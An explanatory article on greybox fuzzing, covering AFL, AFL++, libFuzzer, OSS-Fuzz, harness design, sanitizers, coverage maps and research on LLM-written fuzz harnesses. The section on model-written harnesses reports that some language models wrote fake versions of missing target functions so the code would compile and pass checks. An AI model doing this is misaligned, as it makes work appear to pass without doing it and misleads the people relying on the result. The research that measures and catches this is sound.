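# Greybox fuzzing: how feedback-guided testing finds software bugs, and how it has been adapted to AI systems

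## What greybox fuzzing is and where it came from

Greybox fuzzing is an automated method for finding bugs in software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of slightly altered inputs and monitors a signal that takes little compute to collect. It keeps the inputs that made the program do something new and alters them again. The signal is usually a record of which parts of the code ran, in which case the method is called coverage-guided fuzzing. Fuzzers mostly report crashes and hangs. Crashes matter for security because they mean the program has entered a state its author did not plan for, and an attacker can sometimes control what it does next. Researchers have also adapted the method to test AI systems, including trained networks, the libraries that run them, and the servers that respond to users.

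The method exists because nobody can try every input. An input of n bytes can take 256ⁿ different values. Fuzzers typically execute hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, according to *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a post from GitHub's security lab. At a thousand a second, trying every four-byte input would take about fifty days, and trying every eight-byte input would take nearly 600 million years. Real inputs such as images and documents are often thousands of bytes long.

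Picking inputs at random rarely tests much of a program either. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that the field's founder Barton Miller co-wrote, describes a common layout in which a program first checks the format of its input, then works out which operation the input specifies, and then carries it out. Random bytes nearly always fail the first check. A tester can send billions of them to a database and exercise little beyond the code that rejects malformed queries. This does find bugs in that code, but mostly misses bugs in the later stages.

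### Blackbox, greybox and whitebox

Testers classify fuzzers by how much information each fuzzer has about the inside of the target, the program under test. A blackbox fuzzer has none. It sends an input and checks only whether the target crashes or hangs. This makes it easy to set up and quick to run, but if neither happens, the fuzzer can't distinguish an input that passed the format check from one that failed on the first byte, so it can't use that progress to choose later inputs.

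Whitebox testing is at the other extreme. The tool analyses the code to work out what an input must contain to send the program down a particular branch, then solves for such an input. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* calls this the most powerful of the approaches and the hardest to implement, and adds that no fuzzer in common use relies on it. The analysis is also slow. If a tool spends a minute analysing the code for each input, one that skips the analysis can try many thousands of inputs in the same time.

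A greybox fuzzer collects a little information about each run of the target program while staying fast. Small probes in the program record which blocks of code ran, and the fuzzer compares that record with the records of earlier runs. It does not analyze what the code is for. In *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a survey of 55 studies, Wienczkowski (2026) concludes that choosing inputs by feedback finds substantially more vulnerabilities than random exploration does. He also criticizes such tools for rarely using the detailed information about a program's structure that static analysis could provide. The criticism describes the tools accurately, but ignoring most of that structure also keeps each run fast.

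In practice, testers combine these categories. *AFL++*, a paper by Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues on one of the main greybox fuzzers, cites tests in which fuzzing with some help from symbolic execution, the standard whitebox technique, found almost three times as many vulnerabilities as symbolic execution alone. Solving for inputs seems to work best when a fuzzer does most of the searching and uses the solver where it gets stuck.

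### The basic loop

Nearly every greybox fuzzer runs some version of the loop below, which simplifies the pseudocode in Oh's (2026) university lecture slides.

```
corpus = starting seeds
seen   = feedback from running those seeds

repeat until time runs out:
    seed     = choose(corpus)
    input    = mutate(seed)
    feedback = run(target, input)

    if oracle(input) reports a failure:
        save input as a bug
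    if feedback has something not in seen:
        add input to corpus
        add feedback to seen
```

A seed is an input that the fuzzer mutates to make new ones, and the corpus is its current collection of seeds. A mutation is a small change, such as flipping a bit, deleting a few bytes, or joining the front of one seed to the back of another. The feedback is typically a compact map of the jumps the program made between blocks of code during a run.

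The oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run has failed. The simplest oracle counts only crashes and hangs as failures. Any fuzzer can detect these without knowing what the target is supposed to do, but it will miss wrong output. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that outputs the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which a fuzzer with this oracle would count as correct as long as the compiler doesn't crash. Testers can catch more errors by compiling in sanitizers, which are extra checks that visibly stop the program when it makes an error such as reading past the end of a buffer.

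The last three lines of the loop distinguish greybox fuzzing from blackbox fuzzing. A blackbox fuzzer can mutate seeds too, but its collection of seeds never improves. A greybox fuzzer adds an input to the corpus if it reached new code, even if it crashed nothing, and every later mutation of that input builds on this progress. The documentation of *libFuzzer*, a greybox fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler tools, describes the engine as evolutionary. The comparison fits reasonably well, since mutation produces variation and the inputs that reach new code survive.

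Michał Zalewski wrote AFL, the fuzzer that made this evolutionary loop popular, and described its internals in a mailing-list post, *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (Zalewski, 2014). When a user in the same thread asked to start from no input at all, Zalewski replied that a fuzzer generally needs at least one viable file. Without one, it would at best waste a lot of processor time reaching valid syntax, and at worst never reach it. For instance, it is unlikely to produce a valid PNG image from nothing. The user replied that simple formats should still work, which is true for very simple ones.

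### The "HI!" example

LLVM's documentation for libFuzzer includes a toy program small enough to follow step by step. Its logic comes to this:

```
if the first byte is "H"
    if the second byte is "I"
        if the third byte is "!"
            crash
```

A blackbox fuzzer that generates three random bytes at a time produces "HI!" on average once in 256³ (about 16.8 million) tries. It doesn't use partial matches, such as "H" or "HI?", to guide later tries, so its chance of success is the same each time.

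The documentation includes the log of a libFuzzer run on this program that started from an empty corpus. For each input it keeps, libFuzzer logs the number of executions so far, the input's length and the total coverage. The log doesn't show the inputs' bytes until the crash, so the last column here is inferred from the lengths and the code.

| Execution | Length of the kept input | Coverage so far | Probable content |
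|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 byte | 2 | any byte except "H" |
| 144 | 1 byte | 3 | "H" |
| 157 | 2 bytes | 4 | "H" and a wrong second byte |
| 1,345 | 4 bytes | 5 | "HI" and two more bytes |
| 1,696 | 2 bytes | 6 | "HI" |
| 1,832 | 3 bytes | 6 | "HI" and a wrong third byte |

At execution 1,832, the fuzzer replaced the four-byte input with a shorter one that covers the same code, as libFuzzer does by default. The next log entry is the crash, on the input "HI!".

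The fuzzer needs fewer tries because it keeps inputs that partly match. Once "H" is in the corpus, the fuzzer can leave that byte alone while it tries values for the second. If it always changed the right byte, each letter would take about 256 tries, for a total of about 768, compared with 16.8 million for guessing all three letters at once. In practice, libFuzzer has no way to identify the right byte, so many of its tries change the length of the input or break a letter that was already right. It still got to within one byte of the crash in fewer than two thousand executions.

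Keeping partial matches gives a fuzzer a larger advantage over blind guessing when the target is longer. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of online course notes, uses a similar program whose simulated fault needs the four bytes "bad!". Each blind guess has one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, because the extra byte multiplies the work by 256. A fuzzer that keeps partial matches has to find only one more byte, which takes the same work as each of the others.

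Coverage feedback may not fully explain the result in the libFuzzer log. By default, libFuzzer also traces comparisons, which means it intercepts the program's comparison instructions and uses the compared values to guide its mutations. According to LLVM's documentation, this slows the fuzzer but is very likely to improve results. When the program compares its input with a particular value, the fuzzer can try that value instead of having to find it by chance. Every mutation in the printed log is an ordinary edit, such as changing or erasing bytes, so tracing may have contributed little here. But the log records a single run with one random seed and both features on, so it can't be used to work out how much each one helped.

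The example is also easier to fuzz because the program checks one byte at a time. If it compared all three bytes in a single operation, "HI?" would produce the same coverage as "xyz", and the fuzzer would have no partial match to keep. Fioraldi and colleagues call these obstacles roadblocks and give long comparisons and checksums as the typical cases. Much of the research since AFL has focused on getting past them.

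### From a class project to AFL

Fuzzing is older than coverage feedback. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Miller was logged on from home to a UNIX system at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, over a telephone modem with no error correction. Line noise put garbage characters into his commands, which was normal at the time. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, he was surprised that the garbage crashed programs people depended on, including text editors and network utilities.

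Miller offered the problem as a project in his graduate class on operating systems. Three teams attempted it, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded. They fed random input to UNIX utilities on several systems, crashed 25% to 33% of the utilities, and traced each crash to its cause. Testing researchers at the time expected more formal prose and more equations, and one reviewer of the paper's first submission suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in 1990.

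Those first tools were blackbox fuzzers that generated every input from scratch. Miller's group repeated the study at intervals. In 2020, after decades of better tools, software still had too many bugs that the classic random fuzzers could find, many of them of the same types as before.

AFL, short for American Fuzzy Lop (a breed of rabbit), came out in November 2013. It mutated existing files and used coverage to decide which of the mutated files to keep. Zalewski assumed that most users would not read the manual and that many had never fuzzed anything, so he tried to make it easy to "hit the ground running", as he put it in the 2014 thread. People soon used it to find bugs in widely used software, including OpenSSL, PHP, Firefox and SQLite. Researchers used AFL as a baseline for comparison and modified its code. It also became the standard teaching example, and the algorithms in *Greybox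 Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, come from AFL.

libFuzzer applies the same idea in a different place. Where AFL runs a whole program on a file, libFuzzer sits inside the same process as a software library and calls one function over and over with new bytes. The tester writes that function, the harness, to pass the bytes on to the code of interest. LLVM's documentation points to a tutorial that shows how to detect Heartbleed, the notorious 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, in one second.

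### Which tools are alive in 2026

AFL itself is no longer actively developed. Its changelog lists no releases between November 2017 and July 2019, and the July 2019 version changed only comments and licence headers. The last release was in June 2020.

AFL++ replaced AFL. A group of volunteers started it as a fork after AFL had gone 18 months without maintenance. By then, many improvements existed as separate academic forks and community patches that were hard to combine. Fioraldi and colleagues gathered them into one tool and tested a selection of them, both in combination and against each other. Each technique helped on some targets and hurt on others, so no single configuration was best, and AFL++ leaves many of the choices to its users. The project is active. Red Hat's *american-fuzzy-lop-4.35c is available* (2025), a bug tracker entry, records a new release in late December 2025 that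 Fedora Linux packaged within two weeks.

Andrea Fioraldi and Dominik Maier, two of the four maintainers listed on AFL++'s project page, also wrote LibAFL, a library for building custom fuzzers. It suits targets that ready-made fuzzers handle badly, and security researchers were using it in the autumn of 2026. In *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*, Marchand (2026) used LibAFL to build a fuzzer for programs that move through a series of internal states, and explained why the fuzzer failed to find the vulnerability named in the title.

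libFuzzer is in between. Its original authors have stopped active work on it and moved to another engine, Centipede. LLVM's documentation promises fixes for important bugs and tells users not to expect major new features. That is less of a problem for existing users than it sounds, because a libFuzzer harness does not depend on libFuzzer, and testers can run the same function under AFL++ and other engines.

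### OSS-Fuzz

The largest public user of these tools is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in December 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. Volunteers or maintainers enrol a project and supply harnesses, and Google runs the fuzzers on its own machines and reports what they find. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had enrolled 47 projects and found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. It was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day.

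According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. GitHub later put the number of projects at more than 1,300. Google's page lists libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz as the supported fuzzing engines.

The number of projects overstates how much code the service tests well. GitHub's post describes 29 new vulnerabilities that its author found in December 2024 in GStreamer, the framework that opens multimedia files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but the project had only two active harnesses, which together reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz doesn't test them at all, though their developers may still believe it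 does. A fuzzer can't find bugs in code that its harnesses never reach, and people still do most of the work of writing harnesses.

People have also had to fix the bugs, but OSS-Fuzz has begun to do part of that work. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service now passes memory-safety crashes in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the root cause and drafts a patch. The pipeline tests each patch against the crash that prompted it, and Google's engineers review the proposed patches during the beta phase.

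## Preparing a program to be fuzzed

Before starting a campaign (one fuzzing run of a set length on one target), a tester must build a version of the program for fuzzing. The tester compiles the code with a compiler that inserts the coverage probes, writes a harness that passes inputs to the program, adds sanitizers, and switches off features that would reject nearly every mutated input. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because a fuzzer can run for weeks on a harness that reaches almost none of the code.

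### The harness

A program that reads a file, such as an image converter, may not need a harness, since the fuzzer can start it on each new file. A library only has functions for other programs to call, so someone has to write the code that calls them. The usual form is the one that LLVM documents for libFuzzer:

```c++
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *Data, size_t Size) {
  parse_image(Data, Size);   // the library function under test
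  return 0;
}
```

`Data` points to the bytes the fuzzer made, and `Size is the number of bytes. The middle line calls an imaginary image parser. In a real harness, the tester's own code goes there, and it can be long. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what this code has to do: turn raw bytes into arguments of the right types, call the library's functions in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release all the memory it used.

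LLVM gives several rules for this function, most of which are needed because the fuzzer calls it many times in the same process.

- **Accept any input**, including empty, huge and malformed ones. The fuzzer will produce all of these. If a harness reads the fourth byte of a two-byte input, the resulting error is the harness's fault and says nothing about the library.
- **Never call `exit()`.** This would end the process, and libFuzzer runs inside that process.
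- **Be fast.** LLVM advises against logging, heavy memory use and algorithms of cubic or greater complexity. A harness that takes ten milliseconds instead of one gets through a tenth as many inputs.
- **Be deterministic.** If the same input can take different routes through the code, the fuzzer can't distinguish new coverage due to a mutation from new coverage due to chance.
- **Avoid changing global state.** Otherwise one input can affect the next, and a crash may depend on a series of inputs when the fuzzer has saved only the last. LLVM calls this rule an ideal rather than a strict requirement.
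- **Keep the target narrow.** A library that parses several formats should have one harness for each. With a single harness, the fuzzer would waste many tries combining pieces of unrelated formats.

The function may start threads, but it should wait for them to finish before it returns so that none are still running when the next input arrives.

### Making each run cheap

For a small input, starting the program can take longer than processing the data. The simplest fuzzer makes the operating system load the program, link its libraries and initialise the C library for every input. AFL's fork server does this once. The program stops at its first instrumented function, and the operating system clones the stopped process for each input. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times on fast targets, though it describes itself as "rather outdated".

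A deferred start moves the stopping point past the program's own slow setup, so each clone begins with the setup already done. This makes some targets at least 10 times faster. According to the instructions in Chromium's source code, the tester has to choose a point before the program reads anything about the fuzzed input, even its size. Otherwise every clone would start with the same old data.

Persistent mode avoids cloning the process for each input. A loop in the target handles one input after another, and the example in Android's copy of the instructions sets the loop to 1,000 iterations. This makes fuzzing at least five times faster on fast targets. AFL++'s guide to fuzzing source code describes fuzzing without this mode as hobby use.

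libFuzzer also reuses one process, and puts the fuzzer in it too. The faster methods give up some isolation:

| Method | Process for each input | Can memory left by one input affect the next? | Does a crash stop the fuzzer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork server | New clone | No | No |
| Deferred start | New clone, made after setup | No | No |
| Persistent mode | Reused | Yes, if the target keeps state | No |
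| libFuzzer's default | Reused, and shared with the fuzzer | Yes, if the target keeps state | Yes |

libFuzzer also has an experimental fork mode, which does the fuzzing in child processes. By default it continues after an input runs out of time or memory, and the tester can tell it to continue after crashes as well.

Running each test in its own process slows fuzzing most when the target is slow to start. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer for programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Separate processes keep tests from interfering with each other and make it easier to attribute an error to an input, but each process must initialise NVIDIA's CUDA software, which takes a long time. The developers therefore adapted their harnesses to persistent mode.

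AFL++ runs libFuzzer harnesses in persistent mode too, so they get this speed without any changes.

### Sanitizers and their cost

Each sanitizer checks for a different kind of error and slows the program by a different amount. The table shows the main ones that AFL++ supports. The slowdowns come from *SAND* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024), which saved a million fuzzer-made inputs for each of 12 programs and timed different builds on them.

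| Sanitizer | What it detects | Average slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer (ASan) | Access outside a buffer or to memory already freed | 3.6 times | 2.4 to 6.0 |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) | Operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as signed integer overflow | 2.0 times | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| MemorySanitizer (MSan) | Use of memory that the program never set | 45.5 times | 11.7 to 68.4 |
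| ThreadSanitizer (TSan) | Threads that access the same data in an unsafe order | Not measured | |
| Control-flow integrity (CFISan) | Illegal jumps, mostly from treating an object as the wrong type | Not measured | |
| LeakSanitizer (LSan) | Memory that the program never releases | Not measured | |

The MSan figure may not apply to every setup. The MSan builds ran at 35 to 45 inputs a second on all 12 programs, even though the plain builds ran at anywhere from 410 to 2,964. This suggests a fixed overhead of over 20 milliseconds per run, which persistent mode might largely avoid.

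Testers can't put ASan and MSan in the same build, because they need the same bookkeeping memory. AFL++'s guide recommends running several copies of the fuzzer at once, with only one copy for each type of sanitizer. The copies exchange inputs, so those with sanitizers eventually check the inputs found by the faster copies without them.

Kong and colleagues' SAND reduces the overhead further. In their tests, only 1.3% of inputs triggered a bug on average, so most sanitized runs found no bugs. SAND fuzzes a build without sanitizers and records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes, ignoring their order. If that set of jumps is new, SAND runs the input again on the sanitized builds.

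This works because an input that triggers a bug usually takes an unusual route through the program. In one bug in the image library libtiff, the program frees a buffer and normally allocates a new one before writing to it. The faulty route skips the allocation, which shows up in the coverage even when nothing crashes. Fewer than 2% of inputs took a new route, but over 96% of the buggy runs did. In 24 hours, SAND ran 2.6 times as many inputs as ordinary fuzzing with ASan and UBSan and found 51% more bugs. Compared with ordinary fuzzing with MSan, it ran 15 times as many inputs and found 242% more bugs.

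AFL++'s *Changelog* lists SAND as new in version 4.31c. Users can choose how many inputs SAND sends to the sanitizers. The strictest setting sends 4 to 10 times as many as the default. The least strict sends only inputs that increase coverage, and it missed about 15% of the bugs in Kong and colleagues' evaluation. AFL++'s *Notes for Asan* has an older suggestion, which is to build up a corpus without ASan and check it with ASan afterwards. This is nearly the same as SAND's least strict setting, so it probably misses a similar share of bugs.

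### Errors that do not crash

Sanitizers check rules that apply to programs in general, so they don't check whether a particular function returns the right result. A tester can add such checks with assertions, which are statements that stop the program if a condition is false. For instance, a harness for a compression library can compress the input, decompress the result, and abort if it doesn't get the original bytes back. The fuzzer then reports the wrong answer as a crash.

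Differential testing is useful when nobody can easily state the right answer. The harness gives the same input to two implementations of the same specification and compares the results:

```
a = first_parser(input)
b = second_parser(input)
if a and b differ:
    abort
```

The second implementation could be a competing library, an earlier version, or a simple version that is too slow for normal use. A test like this would catch a compiler that produces the wrong output, unless the second compiler made the same mistake.

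A disagreement between two implementations doesn't show which one is wrong, and the test misses any mistake they share. Many specifications also allow more than one correct result, so two correct programs may list the same items in different orders or round the last digit of a number differently. The tester has to ignore enough of these differences to avoid false alarms, but not so many that the comparison misses bugs.

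### Checksums and random numbers

Some features that are useful in a finished program make it hard to fuzz. For example, a PNG image stores a checksum for each chunk of data. When a fuzzer changes a byte in a chunk, the checksum no longer matches, and a decoder that checks it can reject the chunk before decoding its contents.

Random numbers cause a different problem. The XML library libxml uses them in its hash tables, which are structures for looking up data. If a program seeds its random number generator from the clock, two runs on the same input can execute different code. The fuzzer treats the difference as new behaviour and fills the corpus with redundant inputs.

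LLVM proposes that developers switch such features off in a special build. They mark the relevant code with a name that also warns against releasing the result:

```c
#ifdef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
  srand(0);          // the same sequence on every run
#else
  srand(time(0));    // a sequence that depends on the clock
#endif
```

A similar block can make a checksum test always succeed. AFL++'s compilers define the name automatically, so if the developers have already marked the code, the tester needs no extra step. However, the fuzzer then tests a slightly different program. If a crashing input has a wrong checksum, someone has to correct the checksum before checking whether the ordinary build crashes too.

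### Signs of a bad harness

Unstable coverage is one sign that a target keeps state between inputs. AFL++ displays a stability value for how consistently the target behaves when the fuzzer repeats an input. According to Debian's *README.persistent_mode.md*, if this value is lower in persistent mode than outside it, the target is keeping state. Testers can trace the unstable coverage to particular source files and leave those files out of the instrumentation, as the instructions in Android's source code explain. This removes the noise but doesn't stop the target from keeping state.

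A harness can also cause crashes that look like bugs in the library. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a model-written harness for the video library libaom that used one input byte to choose between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer chose the larger format, ASan reported a buffer overflow several layers down in libaom's encoder. This looked like a library bug because the crash was in libaom's code and the harness had called a public function with arguments of the right types. However, the harness had broken a rule in a header file that did not appear in the crash report.

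The third common failure is code that the fuzzer never reaches. Another harness from the same paper tested `deflate`, the main compression function in the zlib library. The harness compiled and ran, but it never called the function that sets the optional gzip header, so the code for handling that header never ran. Mutating the input could not fix this, because the harness determined which functions were called. Someone reading a coverage report line by line can see the gap, but a list of the functions reached would not show it, because `deflate` counts as covered.

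Experienced developers make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used an AI agent to review 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was running for 70 projects, and it found faults in 53. Maintainers had confirmed 45 of these and fixed 35 by the time of the paper. Fourteen of the faults caused false crashes. In a one-minute test, a repaired harness for the image library OpenCV covered almost 11 times as much code as the original. An OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order, and correcting this exposed a memory error that had been in the code for over 25 years. The true number of faulty harnesses may be higher, because the agent dropped any case it could not repair in five attempts without losing coverage.

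### Harnesses written by language models

Writing harnesses by hand limits how much code people can fuzz, so researchers have tried to get language models to write them. Models do well on simple code. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to write harnesses for functions from programming contests, and 94.5% of the harnesses compiled and ran. Functions in real libraries are harder because they often depend on objects that other functions must set up first.

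Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, tested LLM-written harnesses for 243 functions, each from a different OSS-Fuzz project. To count as a success, a harness had to compile, call the real function, run for a minute without crashing and increase coverage. Guided only by error messages, GPT-5 mini succeeded within three attempts on 60% of the C functions and 55% of the C++ functions. Its success rates rose to 88% and 81% with the researchers' system, HarnessAgent, which let it look up definitions, header files and examples of how other code used the function.

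Compiling is a poor test of a harness, because models that couldn't find the function they needed sometimes wrote a fake one to make the code compile. In a preliminary experiment on 85 functions, 61 of the harnesses DeepSeek wrote with minimal information about the code passed the usual checks, but 24 of these contained fakes. HarnessAgent rejects any harness that defines its own version of the target function.

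Harnesses that passed every check still had problems in longer runs. After an hour of fuzzing, 75% of HarnessAgent's harnesses had increased coverage inside the target function, while 12.5% had never reached it. Yang and colleagues then generated about 1,850 harnesses for 11 libraries and ran each for an hour. They found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Some harnesses freed memory that the library was still using, and others called internal functions without the necessary setup.

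QuartetFuzz, Sheng and colleagues' system, tries to catch these errors before fuzzing starts. One agent studies how existing code uses the library, and another writes the harness and then constructs inputs designed to break it. The researchers took 100 functions that already had good human-written harnesses, hid those harnesses, and asked three systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write replacements. QuartetFuzz produced 96 harnesses that built and covered some code, compared with 74 for an academic system called PromeFuzz and 64 for Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Its average line coverage was 17.7%, the same as that of the human-written harnesses. The runs lasted ten minutes and used no seeds, so this result may not hold in a long campaign with a good corpus.

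The extra checks accounted for much of the improvement. Without the self-made attacks, the number of working harnesses fell from 96 to 84, and without the study of existing code it fell to 83. The best of five models given little more than a written checklist and a way to retry failed builds produced 79 working harnesses.

On 23 real projects, QuartetFuzz's harnesses initially produced 81 crashes, and the system attributed 44 of them to errors in the harnesses. It reported the other 37, plus five bugs from later runs with better seeds. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42 reports and rejected two. The paper's false-positive rate of 4.8% counts the 11 reports still awaiting review as real bugs, so the rate could rise.

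FuzzAgent automates more of the process. Starting from only a library's source code, its agents write the build script, collect seeds, write harnesses, run the fuzzer and investigate crashes. When coverage stops growing, an agent looks for the condition that blocks progress and works out which function calls would change it. For the zlib harness above, that means adding the call that sets the header. (FlashFuzz generates harnesses for machine-learning libraries.)

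Lyu and colleagues compared FuzzAgent with three earlier systems, PromptFuzz, PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz, using DeepSeek V3.2 as the model for all four. The branch counts below cover the 15 libraries that every system could handle.

| System | Generated harnesses that passed its checks | Branches covered | Crashes it judged to be library bugs | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 12.6% | 92,909 | 89 | 94.4% |
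| PromeFuzz | 27.6% | 88,266 | 316 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 20.6% | 89,216 | 439 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 59.8% | 137,900 | 128 | 20.3% |

FuzzAgent's lower error rate comes largely from how it investigates crashes. PromeFuzz uses a model to judge a crash from the error report and a summary of the library's functions. FuzzAgent reruns the crash in a debugger, reads the values in memory, and searches for the library's rules about those values. In the libaom case, this would show that the image format and the allocated memory did not match.

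Across 20 libraries, FuzzAgent covered 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library. It covered more branches on every library except OpenSSL, which has 139 harnesses. There, OSS-Fuzz covered about twice as many. FuzzAgent's advantage therefore seems largest where people have put the least work into harnesses.

These comparisons also depend on which harnesses happen to be generated. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the whole process five times, FuzzAgent's coverage varied by about 10% between sets of harnesses, but by 1.3% between fuzzing runs on the same set. PromeFuzz's developers had reported 1.22 times PromptFuzz's coverage from a single round of generation, but in the repeated experiment PromeFuzz reached 0.95 times.

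False crashes matter because volunteers often have to deal with them. When Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied and 10% refused. Those who replied were mainly concerned about the number of false reports they had received from earlier automated tools.

Better models should reduce the problem. Lyu and colleagues gave 20 of FuzzAgent's mistaken bug reports to a newer model, GLM-5.2, which correctly traced 14 of them to the harness. Other cases depend on unwritten rules. FuzzAgent reported that the video library libvpx could run out of memory on a very large image, and the maintainers closed the report because the format allows images up to 65,536 pixels on each side.

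## How a fuzzer decides that an input did something new

A greybox fuzzer checks after every run whether the input did something new, so the check has to be fast. AFL uses a table of 65,536 one-byte counters, which is small enough to scan in microseconds. AFL++ and libFuzzer still use versions of this design.

### Recording edges

A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them. An edge is a jump from one block to the next, and edge coverage is a record of the edges that a run took. AFL's compiler adds a few instructions at each branch point. Zalewski's whitepaper on AFL, which AFL++ still publishes, reduces them to three steps:

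```
current = this block's random number
map[current XOR saved] += 1
saved = current, shifted right by one bit
```

The first line loads the current block's number, which the compiler picked at random. Because the numbers are random, AFL can compile the files of a large project separately without tracking which numbers it has already used.

The second line combines this number with a value saved from the previous block using XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits of two binary numbers differ. The result is the edge's position in the table, known as the coverage map, and the line adds one to the counter there. The third line shifts the current number right by one bit, which halves it and drops any remainder, and saves the result for the next block.

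Suppose block A has the number 4 and block B has the number 9. When the program jumps from A to B, the saved value is 2, and 9 XOR 2 is 11 (in binary, 1001 and 0010 give 1011).

| Jump | Calculation | Map entry | Entry without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 9 XOR 2 | 11 | 13 |
| B to A | 4 XOR 4 | 0 | 13 |
| A to A | 4 XOR 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B to B | 9 XOR 4 | 13 | 0 |

Without the shift, the fuzzer couldn't distinguish between a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A. Every block that jumps directly to itself would also use entry 0.

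Edges carry more information than blocks. A run through A, B, C, D and E covers the same blocks as a run through A, B, D, C and E, but the second run takes three edges that the first does not. Zalewski chose edges because security vulnerabilities more often come from unexpected transitions between blocks than from reaching a new block.

### Hit counts

AFL also considers how many times a run took each edge. Keeping an input for every new count would flood the corpus, so AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges, or buckets:

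`1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, 128+`

AFL keeps an input if it takes a new edge or moves a known edge's hit count into a bucket that no earlier input reached for that edge. A block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. Because there are eight buckets, AFL can record which ones an edge has reached in one byte, with one bit per bucket, and check many edges with a single instruction.

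That convenience is partly why there are eight buckets. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2022), a paper on fuzzing programs without their source code, describes the ranges as an artifact of AFL's implementation and leaves open which ranges would work best.

AFL never compares whole paths. The whitepaper illustrates this with three runs:

1. A → B → C → D → E
2. A → B → C → A → E
3. A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → D → E

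The second run is new because it contains the edges C to A and A to E. The third follows a different path from the other two, but every edge in it already appears in one of them, so AFL would discard it if it ignored hit counts. Discarding such inputs keeps the corpus manageable, since a program with loops can have an almost unlimited number of paths. But AFL also groups hit counts into buckets and compares those. The third run takes the edge from A to B three times, while the earlier runs take it only once, so AFL would keep the input unless another input had already reached the same counts.

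One-byte counters wrap around to zero after 255, so an edge that runs exactly 256 times looks as if it never ran. Zalewski considered this rare enough to accept. Fioraldi and colleagues tested two fixes in their AFL++ paper. Freezing the counter at 255 made the fuzzer perform worse overall. Skipping zero when the counter wraps improved coverage and speed, and it became the default in AFL++ for most kinds of instrumentation.

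### When two edges share an entry

Because AFL numbers blocks at random, two edges can share the same map entry. If an earlier input took one of them, the fuzzer may not detect that a new input took the other, and may discard it even though it reached new code. Hit counts help a little, since the new edge can still push the shared counter into a new bucket.

According to the whitepaper, 0.75% of edges collide in a program with 1,000 branches. The share is 7% at 10,000 branches, 14% at 20,000 and 30% at 50,000. These figures are close to what random placement predicts. If *n* edges fall at random on a map of *m* entries, the expected number that land on an entry already in use is about

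*n* − *m*(1 − e^(−*n*/*m*))

Zalewski expected most targets to have between 2,000 and 10,000 branches, which would make collisions a minor problem. AFL++'s *afl-clang-lto* guide says that collisions are an underestimated problem and that the average target has 10,000 to 50,000 instrumented blocks. In the guide's example, a program built with the image library libtiff had 12,071 instrumented locations. AFL++'s compiler estimated that the old scheme would have produced 1,046 collisions, and the formula above gives the same number.

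A much larger map would reduce collisions but slow the fuzzer. If any block could jump to any other, a program with only 1,024 blocks would need a map with over a million entries to give each possible edge its own. The fuzzer would have to process all of them after every run, and the map probably wouldn't fit in the processor's fast cache.

AFL++ avoids the problem by giving each edge in the program its own number. Once all the program's files are together, its link-time compiler inserts an extra block into each edge and assigns the edge the next free number. This guarantees that no two edges share an entry, and the resulting programs run 10% to 25% faster than those from AFL++'s older LLVM mode. Linking everything at once can make compilation much slower. Collision-free numbering is the default both in the link-time mode and in PCGUARD, AFL++'s other main mode.

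Sequential numbering has drawbacks too. PCGUARD can't record edges from indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. The map also has to grow with the program, so a large program's map takes longer to process after each run.

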